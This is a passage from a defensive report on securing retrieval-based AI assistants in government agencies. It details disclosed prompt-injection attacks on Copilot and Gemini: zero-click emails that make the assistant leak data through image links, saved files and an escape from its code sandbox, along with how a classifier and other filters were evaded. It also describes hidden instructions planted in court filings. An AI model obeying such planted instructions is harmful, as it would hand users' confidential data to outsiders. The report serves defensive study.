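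Inheritance only works if the sources have labels, and it passes on any mistakes in them. Administrators rank Microsoft's labels in a single order of priority, which works for Confidential and Secret but not for restricted categories, which have no such order. A report drawn from LANTERN and a second restricted programme needs both categories, and choosing the higher of two labels would drop one of them. An administrator could create a combined label for each pair that is likely to occur, but ten categories make 45 possible pairs. An inherited label also doesn't replace the ACL, so Brandt's summary of the pier security survey still needs the survey's list of readers.

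### Tests on classified collections

None of the designs measured here has a published test on a classified collection. Zhong and colleagues generated their users and roles with a program. Thornton used real emails and annual reports but invented the permissions, using departments or industries as groups and assigning sensitivity levels with simple rules. Al Masoud and colleagues used a model to write their articles. Agencies may have run their own trials and kept the results secret.

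Real collections are likely to be harder to handle than simulated ones because they have old labels, missing paragraph markings, ACLs that nobody has reviewed for years, and users who belong to several programmes. The speed figures may hold up reasonably well, since they depend mostly on how many chunks each person is allowed to read. The leakage figures of zero depend on correct labels, and no simulation can show how many of an agency's labels are correct.

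An agency can test its own system without exposing anything by adding harmless dummy documents for each label and ACL, each with a unique phrase, and creating a test account for each kind of user. A program then submits thousands of questions from every account and looks for forbidden phrases in the context, the answers, the citations and the cache. If 3,000 randomly chosen questions produce no leak, the true leak rate is probably below 0.1%. Covering every combination of account and label matters more than the number of questions, because a missing filter tends to cause leaks every time for one kind of user and never for the others. The agency should repeat the test after each software update and include an account whose access it has just removed.

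## Flaws found in deployed assistants

An agency that buys a finished assistant can also run the dummy-document test, because the test requires only test accounts and harmless files. But an assistant that passes can still leak data. In the attacks on Microsoft's Copilot described below, outsiders could steal data even though the assistant read only what its user was allowed to read.

### What a disclosure can show

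Security researchers who find a flaw in a product usually report it privately to the supplier, wait for a fix, and then publish an account of the flaw, called a vulnerability disclosure. Most serious flaws also get a CVE number, which identifies them in a public catalogue.

A disclosure shows that somebody broke a working product with its real safeguards switched on. Most of the experiments in earlier sections can't show this because the researchers built the systems they attacked. But a disclosure rarely gives an attack success rate, because researchers publish the steps that worked and seldom count failed attempts. Disclosures also leave out products that resisted attack. Once the supplier fixes the flaw on its own servers, outsiders can no longer verify the disclosure by repeating the attack.

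The researchers also tend to work for companies that sell protection. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes a serious flaw in detail and then recommends a product from Ravia's own company. This commercial interest is a reason to be careful with phrases such as "complete compromise", though not to doubt the flaw itself, which Microsoft fixed.

### EchoLeak

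Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using its user's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, found that an outsider could steal data from it by sending one email. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the team reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finished its fix in May, and the team published its findings on 11 June.

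The attack was "zero-click", meaning the victim didn't have to open the attacker's email or click on anything. They only had to ask Copilot an ordinary question that made it retrieve the email. The email contained instructions for the model to pick out the most sensitive item in its context and put it in the address of an image. The victim's browser then requested the image, and in doing so sent the item to the attacker's server.

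Four safeguards should have interfered:

1. A classifier checked incoming text for injected instructions. The attackers' email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, so the classifier let it through.
2. A filter removed links and images with outside addresses from Copilot's answers. It missed some of the ways of writing them.
3. The Copilot page had a list of places from which the browser could load images. The attacker's server wasn't on it, but a Microsoft Teams service was, and that service would fetch any address it received.
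4. Copilot normally names its sources, which might have led the victim to the email. The email told it not to.

The classifier's failure is the hardest to repair because normal work emails also contain instructions. The second and third safeguards were ordinary code with incomplete rules, so Microsoft can repair them by adding the missing rules.

Ravia also explains how the attackers got Copilot to retrieve the email without knowing what the victim would ask. They wrote a long email with sections on many common workplace subjects. Once the software split it into chunks, each section could match a different question. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics but doesn't say how often.

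Even a low retrieval rate could be enough, because the email stays in the mailbox. Suppose each question has an independent 2% chance of retrieving it. Over 50 questions

chance of at least one retrieval = 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

An outsider who submits one document gets a new chance for the attack to work each time the victim asks a question. The attacker can also send the same email to twenty officers.

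The attack could expose anything in Copilot's context, including earlier messages in the conversation and files it had fetched for the victim. A single image address of 2,000 characters, which browsers handle easily, holds roughly 300 words. That is too little for a case file but enough for an informant's name and the place of a meeting.

Ravia calls the central weakness an "LLM scope violation", in which an instruction in an untrusted email makes the model use trusted data unrelated to that email. This is an instance of Hardy's confused deputy, and the EchoLeak attack exploited two such deputies. The model read files for the attacker, and the Teams service then contacted a server whose images the victim's browser would have blocked. In their academic case study *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral stress that the attacker needed no account on the victim's system.

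### SearchLeak

A year later, the security company Varonis published a second way to steal data from Copilot. This attack needed one click. According to *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026), the data an attacker could steal included email messages, meeting details, private organisational files and one-time login codes.

The SearchLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot could expose data when a victim clicked a link to Copilot's own search page with the search text already written into the address. According to *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, an alert from Thailand's national computer emergency team (ThaiCERT), Copilot could treat this text as an instruction, search the data the victim was authorised to access, and put the results into outgoing requests. Underhill (2026), in *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, adds that the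 attacker didn't need to break into an account or gain extra privileges.

TechRadar names two more flaws in the chain. One was a race condition, in which the outcome depends on which of two steps finishes first. The browser apparently acted on the answer before Copilot's page had made it safe. The other was in Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and let the attacker make Bing's servers fetch an address that the attacker chose. As in EchoLeak, a trusted Microsoft service passed the data on.

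SearchLeak falls between direct and indirect injection. An attacker wrote the instruction, but it reached Copilot where the victim's question would normally go. That weakens any defence that trusts the user's request. CaMeL, for example, makes its plan from that request, so the attacker would have determined the plan. To prevent this, the software would have to treat text from a link as untrusted until the user confirms it.

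Microsoft fixed the SearchLeak flaw on its own servers in June 2026. Varonis had already shown that the consumer version of Copilot was open to a similar one-click attack called Reprompt. According to The Next Web, Varonis reported Reprompt in August 2025 and Microsoft fixed it in January 2026, but SearchLeak still worked against the enterprise version, which is supposed to have extra guardrails.

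### ReLeak

In the summer of 2026, the EchoLeak team, by then part of Cato Networks, found three more ways to take data out of Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed them on 3 December. All three began with an email that the victim didn't have to open, and Copilot again retrieved it while answering an ordinary question.

Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, gives the routes and the dates of the fixes.

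| Route out | What carried the data | Safeguard that failed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A program that Copilot ran in its code interpreter | A sandbox meant to have no network access | 17 September |
| Generated file | A link inside a document that Copilot saved | No effective check on the link | 11 November |
| Image | An image address that Bing fetched | Limits on where images may load from | 15 November |

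Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions did not block any of the three. According to Faisal, Cato explained that Copilot could not reliably distinguish untrusted content from legitimate instructions. David C had made a similar point about language models in general.

The image route resembles SearchLeak but doesn't require a click. Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak in June, and the Cato team sent in its reports between 29 July and 20 August. Evidently, Bing could still pass data to outsiders in some cases after the June fix.

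The file route would be hard for an agency to notice. Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF document containing a link that included the stolen text. Microsoft's software later processed the file in the background and followed the link. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, a Russian account based on Cato's report, says the data left Microsoft's servers one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the document. The agency's firewall would not have detected the request, because it never crossed the agency's network. A sensitivity label inherited by the file would presumably not have helped either, since it limits who can open a document and the leak did not depend on anyone opening it.

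In the code route, the attackers got past the network restrictions on the sandbox where Copilot runs Python. Microsoft had promised in its documentation that no traffic could enter or leave such a sandbox. An agency that approved the feature based on this documentation could have discovered the error only by testing. Antipov notes that agents customers build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can use the same code interpreter, although nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them.

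The researchers used AI agents to write test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. Because agents don't tire of this work as people do, attackers can make many more attempts than they could when Microsoft first fixed EchoLeak.

### Why the severity scores disagree

News reports gave SearchLeak scores from 6.5 to 10. The usual scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10 and combines answers to a fixed set of questions. Consider an easy attack over a network that requires no account and exposes a great deal of data, but doesn't alter or disable anything. CVSS 3.1 then gives four possible scores:

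| | Victim has to act | Victim doesn't have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Damage stays within the flawed component | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| Damage extends beyond it | 7.4 | 8.6 |

Published severity scores for SearchLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, differ. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored it 6.5 because the victim had to click. Another outlet had reported a score of 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database, but The Next Web checked both official records and found 6.5 in each. TechRadar's "10/10 critical" matches neither record and may have come from converting Varonis's word "critical" into a number.

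ReLeak's code route first had a CVSS score of 7.4, which Antipov reports later rose to 8.6. The formula would produce this increase if the scorers first counted the victim's question to Copilot as a user action and later stopped counting it. Either choice is defensible, because the victim has to ask a question, but doing so is part of their daily work. Microsoft also rated this flaw Critical. CVSS uses that label only for scores of 9.0 and above, so Microsoft's rating comes from a different scale. Antipov could not confirm public scores for the other two ReLeak flaws.

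The scores don't reflect what the victim can read. In the ports agency, a flaw scored 6.5 that reaches Cole's informant reports would be worse than one scored 8.6 that reaches Ames's travel manual. An agency should therefore set its own priorities based on the clearance and access of the people who use the assistant.

### GeminiJack and other products

In June 2025, the month EchoLeak became public, researchers at Noma Security found a similar flaw, GeminiJack, in Google's products. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* reports that they told Google the day they found it. The flaw affected Gemini Enterprise, a set of assistants for organisations, and Vertex AI Search, a service developers use to build their own search systems. An agency that built its own assistant on Vertex AI Search could therefore have inherited the flaw.

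In the GeminiJack attack on Gemini Enterprise, the attacker planted instructions in a shared document, a calendar invitation or an email. When an employee ran a routine search, the instructions entered the assistant's context. SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* says that the attack could have exposed emails, calendars and documents. Google had fixed the flaw by the time Noma published its findings in December 2025.

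Noma called GeminiJack an architectural weakness, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data*. Expert Insights' *GeminiJack Flaw Shows How A Single Poisoned Workspace File Could Hijack Enterprise* (2025) places that weakness in the retrieval pipeline. This seems right about the entry point, since Google's search worked as designed when it returned a relevant document that somebody had shared with the employee.

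Google Cloud has since adopted a design that could address part of the problem. UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise* describes a check that compares each action an agent proposes with the user's intent and with rules written in plain language. If Ames asks for the inspection date and the agent proposes to search for payroll records, the check could block the search. The check examines tool calls, so it might miss an image that a browser loads from a finished answer. A person, or more likely a model, also has to judge what Ames intended, so the check is less dependable than a rule about where data may go.

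Other researchers have found more ways to extract data from Copilot. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, the write-up of a conference talk, describes flaws that Microsoft has also fixed. One let an attacker send data out through a preview of a web page. The talk also covered persistence and Copilot's memory feature. If an attacker gets an instruction saved in an assistant's memory, deleting the original email does not remove the instruction.

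In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a short commentary on Ravia's report, Willison (2025) says that the same kind of attack had already appeared in a dozen products. He attributes it to systems that combine private data, text from an attacker and a way to send data out. An agency assistant that answers letters from the public has the first two by design, so the way to send data out is usually the one to remove.

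### Correct permissions and stolen data

The email attacks on Copilot work like the stranger's email to Cole at the ports agency. Every permission check passes, and the log records a permitted search by an authorised officer.

Permissions still determine how much an attacker can take. The same email to Ames could expose the grievance file but not the informant reports. If a clerk has accidentally opened a folder of pier surveys to all staff, an attack on any employee can reach it. ThaiCERT advises administrators to reassess access permissions in Microsoft 365. Doing so would reduce the damage from similar flaws but would not prevent them.

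Some of the rules from earlier sections would have stopped the Copilot attacks, provided that Microsoft had applied them without exceptions.

| Attack | Keep outside email away from the model | Remove all images and links from answers | Apply "no write down" to every outgoing request |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SearchLeak | No | Only if done before the browser receives the answer | Yes |
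| ReLeak, image | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ReLeak, generated file | Yes | No | Only if it covers links in saved files |
| ReLeak, code | Yes | No | Only if the sandbox enforces it |

The first column assumes that the attacker writes from outside, as does Microsoft's setting for excluding external email.

The second column is stricter than Microsoft's approach, which was to keep only images from approved addresses. That approach failed in EchoLeak because an approved service would contact any other server on request. Bing did the same in SearchLeak and in ReLeak's image route. An agency that writes its own display code should therefore remove all outside images, or at least ensure that no service on its approved list can forward a request.

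The last column is the most general because it doesn't depend on who wrote the instruction. The rule works only if Bing counts as outside the agency. It is hard to apply everywhere because each new feature may add a route for data to leave. Saving files and running programs made Copilot more useful, but each ability also gave the ReLeak team another way to get data out.

Two other rules would have helped less against EchoLeak. Bhatt and colleagues' participant-aware rule covers messages between people, but the victim was talking only to the assistant. By default, FIDES checks nothing when the assistant only displays an answer, which is when the browser leaked the data.

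### No known victims

Nobody has publicly identified a victim of any of the three Copilot attacks. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected by EchoLeak. ThaiCERT knew of no active exploitation of SearchLeak and noted that the report presented it as a research demonstration. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that Cato knew of no attacks using ReLeak.

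Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak is stronger evidence than Cato's statement, because Microsoft runs the service and has records that could reveal an attack, though Ravia doesn't say how the company checked. Cato can report only what it has heard, since its researchers can't see other customers' conversations.

Victims would also be unlikely to notice a successful attack, and spies would have no reason to disclose one. In EchoLeak, the answer didn't mention the malicious email, and the data went first to a Microsoft address that office computers contact all day. ThaiCERT suggests looking for Copilot search links containing unusual text and for abnormal connections to Bing's image service. That might reveal SearchLeak or ReLeak's image route, but an agency would have to ask Microsoft about the file route.

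A public database can instead overstate harm. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, says that the attack directly caused harm through the theft of data. The researchers had shown only that such theft was possible. Officials who count such entries will overestimate how often attackers steal data through AI assistants.

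The time before each fix matters whether or not anyone exploited the flaws, because customers didn't know about them during that time. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak. Judging by the dates of Cato's reports, it fixed ReLeak's code route in four to seven weeks and the image route in 12 to 16 weeks. Ravia believes no administrator's setting could have prevented the EchoLeak attack. If so, even an agency that knew about the flaw could have done little except turn Copilot off or keep its most sensitive files out of Copilot's reach.

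### Government versions

An agency that used the commercial version of Copilot was exposed to EchoLeak like any other customer. Ravia doesn't mention whether EchoLeak worked in the separate clouds that Microsoft runs for governments, and neither Antipov nor Faisal says whether ReLeak did.

Ravia's report reproduces the Copilot page's list of approved image addresses, two of which appear to belong to Microsoft's clouds for classified American work. One ends in ic.gov, a domain of the US intelligence agencies. The commercial and government services therefore seem to have shared at least some settings, which makes a shared flaw plausible. The list doesn't show that Copilot was running in those clouds at the time, or that the Teams service would have forwarded a request from them.

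On an isolated classified network, the attack would probably have failed even with the same faulty code, because neither the stranger's email nor the image request could have crossed the network's boundary. An unclassified government cloud gives much less protection, because agencies use it to correspond with the public.

Microsoft fixed all these flaws on its own servers, so an agency can't check its installed version to find out whether it was exposed. It has to ask Microsoft whether the agency's cloud had each flaw, when the fix reached that cloud, and whether anyone has searched the cloud's logs for signs that the flaw was exploited before then. The published fix dates don't apply to government clouds if Microsoft updates those on a different schedule.

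## What agencies report, what surveys find and what official guidance asks

Agencies publish far more about how many people use their assistants than about what goes wrong with them. But their announcements do show which documents an assistant may search and who can query it, and therefore how much information a flaw could expose.

### GenAI.mil

The US Defense Department opened GenAI.mil in December 2025 to about three million service members, civilians and contractors, starting with Google's Gemini. Grok and ChatGPT joined it on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

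Officials' counts of GenAI.mil's users don't agree. One count, reported in September, was more than 2 million in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The same week, Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, quoted James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, as saying that 1.7 million people had used the platform, about 500,000 of them nearly every day. Two million people can't have used it in a week if only 1.7 million have ever used it. Mazol may have been repeating an earlier total, since Kelley (2026) had reported his number at the start of July in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. Neither count shows how many people use the platform to search documents.

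The platform is authorised at Impact Level 5, the department's highest level for sensitive unclassified data, so users may enter controlled unclassified information (CUI). *Navy Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise IT Service for CUI, IL5 Generative AI* (Edwards, 2026) describes a January 2026 Navy memo that allows CUI but prohibits health records and personally identifiable information.

Under the Navy's rules, the travel manual is the only one of the ports agency's six documents that the agency could put on GenAI.mil. Four of the others are classified, and the staff grievance file is unclassified but names people. The ban on personal data apparently depends on staff noticing details such as a home address on page 40 before they upload a file.

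GenAI.mil can retrieve passages from files that a user uploads. An assistant that searches only one person's uploads hardly needs ACLs, because that person already has the files, but an assistant shared with other people does need them. The department's staff had created 100,000 agents by April 2026, and the platform's version of ChatGPT includes custom GPTs. Custom GPTs readily leaked their attached files in the 2024 experiment by Qi, Zhang and colleagues, so staff who build one should attach only documents that all its users may read.

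DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) reports a different problem, which a defence official described shortly after the launch. Earlier military tools searched collections that someone had assembled locally or shared with particular users and groups. The official said that Gemini on GenAI.mil also appeared to draw on stored copies of web pages unless the user turned this off, and that the department had given no training that would lead an average user to the setting. Google told DefenseScoop only that the platform uses a form of RAG and pointed to a document on how it curates the index. If the official was right, the model by default used some text written by people outside the department, which makes poisoning easier than in a collection that one unit had chosen itself.

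### GAMECHANGER and the classified networks

GAMECHANGER is a search engine for more than 50,000 defence policy documents. In June 2026 the defence department's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) announced that it would move the service from a separate data platform to GenAI.mil, which all employees can reach. The office gave simpler access as one reason (CDAO, 2026).

Wide access suits policy documents because staff have to follow them, but moving an index to a larger audience can cause oversharing. If, for example, 50 of the 50,000 documents had a restricted readership and only the old platform's login kept other people out, the move would open those 50 to the whole workforce. The announcement doesn't mention permissions on individual documents. An agency planning a similar move should first compare each document's ACL with the new audience.

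Mazol said the department would extend commercial models to its Secret and Top Secret networks and to special access programmes. Separate networks don't enforce the restrictions on those programmes, so a shared index would have to check access to them.

The Army already has a chatbot, CamoGPT, on the Secret network. *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*, an article from SOAA, an association for special operations forces, says CamoGPT can process classified information there and can't access the web. An outsider would therefore have trouble planting a web page for it to read or collecting stolen text from it. CamoGPT still needs an ACL for each document it searches, because a Secret clearance doesn't establish need-to-know.

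### Two British systems

Two British government assistants use narrower collections of documents. The government's Incubator for AI made Redbox, which let civil servants upload documents marked up to OFFICIAL–SENSITIVE and ask questions about them. GOV.UK Chat answers questions from the public using pages published on the government's website. A trial announced in late 2024 was open to up to 15,000 business users.

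Extracting every chunk from GOV.UK Chat would yield only text that is already public. An attacker would need permission to publish on GOV.UK to poison it. The main remaining risks are wrong answers, including those from outdated pages, and direct injections that make a government service write something embarrassing. The ports agency could get the same protection against extraction by building a separate assistant for the travel manual, which all staff may read.

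### The Army, NIPRGPT and NGC2

About 700,000 people across the Pentagon used NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot from the Air Force's research laboratory that could handle only unclassified information. SOAA reports that the Army blocked it in April 2025 over "cybersecurity and data governance" and that it closed at the end of the year.

That phrase is too vague to show what the Army had found, since data governance can cover who may upload a file, who may search it and how long the system keeps it. The block shows that one military service didn't trust a tool another had built, but not that NIPRGPT leaked anything.

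The Army's concerns about Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) were more specific. NGC2 is a data platform on which commanders share battlefield information and run applications from several suppliers. It is not a document assistant, and the dispute did not involve prompt injection. In a September 2025 memo, the Army's chief technology officer, Gabriele Chiulli, rated the prototype a "very high risk". He wrote that the Army could not control who saw what or see what users were doing. After the memo became public, the Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, replied that the memo was part of a process that had helped the service sort through and reduce vulnerabilities.

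The memo described an early prototype, so it is weak evidence about the later system. But a document assistant can inherit the same faults from the platform it searches. If the platform lets Ames open every file, a search that correctly applies Ames's permissions can return any of them. Without a record of users' activity, nobody could later tell what Ames had read.

### Hidden instructions in a court filing

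In July 2026 a plaintiff suing a medical group in Connecticut without a lawyer filed a motion containing nearly invisible text. The text, in white 3-point type, was an instruction to any AI system reading the motion to side with the plaintiff and treat a clerk's earlier ruling as a mistake. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes at length from the court's decision of 6 August.

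The court found the text without special software. According to Antipov, the judge noticed unusually large blank areas while reading printed copies. The court warned the plaintiff, who hid more text in later filings, including a greeting and a link to a comic video. The judge didn't believe the plaintiff's explanation that the first instructions were an audit of whether the court used AI and the later messages were jokes.

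The text hidden in a Connecticut court motion had no effect on the case, because the state's courts don't use AI to review filings. For its article *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, 404 Media gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked it to rule. ChatGPT ruled against the plaintiff and, when asked, replied that it had noticed the hidden instructions and ignored them. One trial with one model can't establish a failure rate, but the result is consistent with tests in which recent models resisted most injections.

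As a penalty, the judge withdrew the plaintiff's permission to file electronically, so the plaintiff may continue the case but must submit every document on paper. Paper filing also works as input sanitisation, because a clerk's scan captures only what is visible on the page. It leaves out white text, hidden columns, file properties and most other hidden content, although the plaintiff told 404 Media that faint grey text might survive. An agency can get much the same effect without paper by converting each page to an image and using software to read the text from it. Neither method removes an instruction or a false statement in ordinary black type.

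The judge called the paper rule the narrowest measure that would reliably deal with the conduct, and he took care to leave the plaintiff able to pursue the case. Other public bodies also have to accept documents from outsiders. A benefits office has to read appeals from people it has no reason to trust, and a regulator has to consider public comments. An agency can keep such documents away from its assistant, as Microsoft's setting does with outside email, but its staff must then read them without the assistant's help. If the agency does use the assistant, it has to assume that some of the documents contain instructions to it.

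A May 2026 case in Brazil is closer to an agency's situation because the court did use AI. Antipov reports that two lawyers hid instructions in white text for the court's system to check their petition only for form and not to question its attachments. The system detected and blocked the text. The court fined the lawyers and referred them to the body that supervises their profession.

Both courts could punish the people responsible because those people had signed their filings. The threat of punishment should deter lawyers, who can lose their livelihoods, but not a foreign intelligence service that sends Cole an email under a false name. The two cases also don't show how common such attempts are, since courts can report only the ones somebody notices.

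### Surveys and oversharing

The National Association of State Chief Information Officers surveyed 51 state and territorial chief information officers in 2025. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* reports that 82% of them said employees used generative AI in their daily work, up from 53% the year before.

The 51 responses cover nearly all the states and territories, so sampling error is a minor concern. The bigger limitation is that each officer answered for a whole government, so a state where one office uses a chatbot may count the same as a state where everybody does. The figure also covers generative AI of every kind, including tools that can't search any agency documents.

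A survey by CoreView, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365, deals more directly with access. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the organisations surveyed had delayed or cancelled Copilot. Of those, 73% said one reason was that it might bring up confidential internal information.

share of all organisations giving this reason ≈ 0.67 × 0.73 ≈ 49%

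So about half the organisations held back for this reason, not the two-thirds that Palmer's opening sentence suggests. CoreView surveyed security leaders, but Palmer doesn't say how many responded or whether any worked for governments. CoreView also benefits when customers worry about permissions. The survey is reasonable evidence that oversharing worries security leaders, but it doesn't measure how often Copilot shows people files they shouldn't see.

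John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, explains that Copilot shows people only what they already have permission to view, but that this is often far more than anyone intended. This happens when staff share a site with the whole organisation, create a public link, or add people to a group that nobody reviews for years. Microsoft lists oversharing among the most common risks of introducing Copilot.

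Before assistants, many of these mistakes went unnoticed because finding the files took effort. Suppose that in 2019 a clerk at the ports agency gave everybody access to the folder containing the staff grievance file. Brandt had no reason to browse the personnel folders and never found it. In 2026 Brandt asks the assistant for help preparing for an annual review, and it quotes a colleague's complaint about Brandt. The search worked correctly, and a check on classification levels wouldn't have helped because the file is unclassified. CUI is especially exposed to oversharing because no higher clearance requirement protects it once its ACL is wrong.

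Michael Bargury told John that his company, Zenity, had seen many cases in which agents revealed important information to employees who should not have had access. Zenity sells tools for monitoring agents, and Bargury gave no numbers, but his explanation is convincing. He said that designers of permission systems assumed tedious searching would discourage curious people, an assumption that does not hold for software.

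Policies that rely on labels can also fail when the labels are correct. In February 2026 Microsoft acknowledged a coding error that let Copilot Chat summarise emails labelled confidential, despite policies meant to block this. As Microsoft described it, the error affected emails in users' own drafts and sent items, so it showed people only their own messages. But an agency may have set such a policy to keep the text out of the model altogether, and the policy failed to do that.

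### Four sets of guidance

Public bodies have responded mainly with advice. *Prompt Injections* (2026), a white paper from the Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit, is for state, local, tribal and territorial governments. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. CISA (2026), one of the two American co-authors, announced it on 1 May.

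The German and French cyber security agencies, BSI and ANSSI, wrote *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026). Zero trust means that a system checks every request, including those from inside the organisation's network. ANSSI put the paper on its website in May 2026, although Privacy Daily's *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025) had covered its publication in August 2025. In the United States, NIST is adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI, a project it describes in *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*.

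| Guidance | Permissions | Checks on text | Does it bind agencies? | Evidence it offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Internet Security | Least privilege; keep track of what the AI can reach | Teach staff to recognise malicious prompts | No | Published attacks, mostly demonstrations |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Least privilege; check authorisation on every request | Sanitise and filter all inputs; validate outputs | No | Invented scenarios and existing frameworks |
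| ANSSI and BSI | Limit the system's access rights | Restrict inputs and outputs | No | A review of typical risks |
| NIST | No overlay for assistants yet | No overlay for assistants yet | The overlays are optional | Its existing catalogue of controls |

All the published guidance includes some version of least privilege, the rule that a person or program should get only the access its task requires. Research supports this advice more strongly than any other, because a model can't reveal a chunk it never received.

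### What the Center for Internet Security recommends

The white paper concludes that prompt injection is likely to be a growing threat to state and local governments. It cites their rapid adoption of generative AI and press reports that attackers are already testing the technique.

Besides least privilege, it recommends an acceptable-use policy, regular log reviews, and human approval before an AI system runs code or acts on sensitive data. A small county could do all of this without writing any software. Training staff to recognise malicious prompts is the weakest of the measures, because the injections that matter most to a document assistant are in text that staff don't see or that looks like normal correspondence.

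Help Net Security summarises the attacks that the paper cites. One of them, Morris II, is a demonstration closely related to RAG in which a malicious email entered an email assistant's database. The assistant later retrieved it and wrote new emails containing the same instructions along with private information. The paper also covers GeminiJack, the flaw in Google's enterprise assistant, and says Google later separated its search service from that assistant.

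Another case involved a released product, the coding assistant Amazon Q. A July 2025 update contained a prompt that told it to delete files and cloud data. Amazon issued a fix two days later. These examples show that such attacks are possible, but not how often an attack on a county's assistant would succeed.

### What the national cyber agencies recommend

The joint guidance covers agents, which it defines as AI systems that plan and act with some autonomy. It applies to an assistant that can send email, but mostly not to one that only answers questions.

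Its advice on permissions is the most detailed of the four. It describes a customer support agent that checks its permissions only at start-up and keeps relying on the result. An attacker who takes over one of the agent's components can then use account functions that should have required a new check. It recommends checking authorisation centrally for each request. In the ports agency, this would end Brandt's access to the pier security survey as soon as the ACL changed, instead of at midnight.

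They also want each agent to have its own identity and cryptographic keys, so that an attacker can't easily impersonate it. That isn't enough for document search, because a search that runs only under the agent's identity has the same fault as one that runs under a shared service account. The guidance comes close to this point with its example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only the requester's. The search service should receive both the agent's and the requester's identities and return only what both may read.

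On sanitisation, the guidance recommends validating all inputs and adding prompt injection filters to "partially mitigate" common risks, which is consistent with the LLMail-Inject results. It recommends confirming the critical parts of an answer against several sources, much as RAGShield does with figures in tax documents. It also recommends RAG to reduce invented answers, but warns that data from outside sources can carry injections into the context. Both points are correct, so an agency that adopts RAG for this purpose also has to deal with the injection risk.

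The guidance gives no attack success rates or test results for its recommendations. Its scenarios are invented, and it describes current methods for evaluating agents as immature. This is a reason to treat its many measures as sensible engineering advice whose individual benefits nobody has established.

The guidance's strictest advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The National Security Agency, part of the US Defense Department, co-wrote it. By then the department's staff had built about 100,000 agents on a platform authorised for sensitive unclassified data. Many of these agents may only do low-risk tasks such as filling in travel forms. Taken literally, though, the advice would keep agents away from controlled unclassified information (CUI), and it fits poorly with plans to put frontier models into special access programmes. The guidance is general advice, so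 the department doesn't have to follow it.

### The German and French principles

ANSSI summarises the joint paper's advice as limiting access rights, making the system's decisions transparent and keeping critical decisions under human supervision. A summary by Universidad de los Andes lists six principles, including authentication and authorisation, and restrictions on inputs and outputs. The paper is meant to raise awareness among IT professionals and is not binding.

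BSI has also published advice on attacks that manipulate a model's input, including prompt injection. The advice is for developers and IT managers in companies and public authorities that run an existing language model. According to Security Affairs' *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs*, the advice recommends secure prompts, filtering, zero trust and monitoring for anomalies. These measures make attacks harder and can reduce the damage, but they don't guarantee immunity. David C gave the same warning about products that claim to stop prompt injection.

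### NIST's unfinished overlays

NIST's guidance could eventually have more practical effect, because US federal agencies already have to apply controls from its catalogue, SP 800-53, to their information systems. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes an overlay as a set of controls selected from the catalogue and adjusted for one kind of system. NIST plans five for AI, including one for organisations that use or adapt a generative assistant.

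NIST had hoped to publish the first public draft of the overlays early in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. On 20 October, the only overlay text on the project's page was an annotated outline from January. The outline covers predictive AI, such as software that screens job applications, but not assistants. The main change that month was a new project name, after an executive order required agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST will not require organisations to use the finished overlays.

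Until then, agencies that deploy a document assistant must work out for themselves which existing controls apply. The outline from NIST (2026) assumes that an organisation already has the "moderate" baseline in place, the set of controls for systems where a failure would do serious harm. That baseline includes access enforcement, information flow control, least privilege and input validation.

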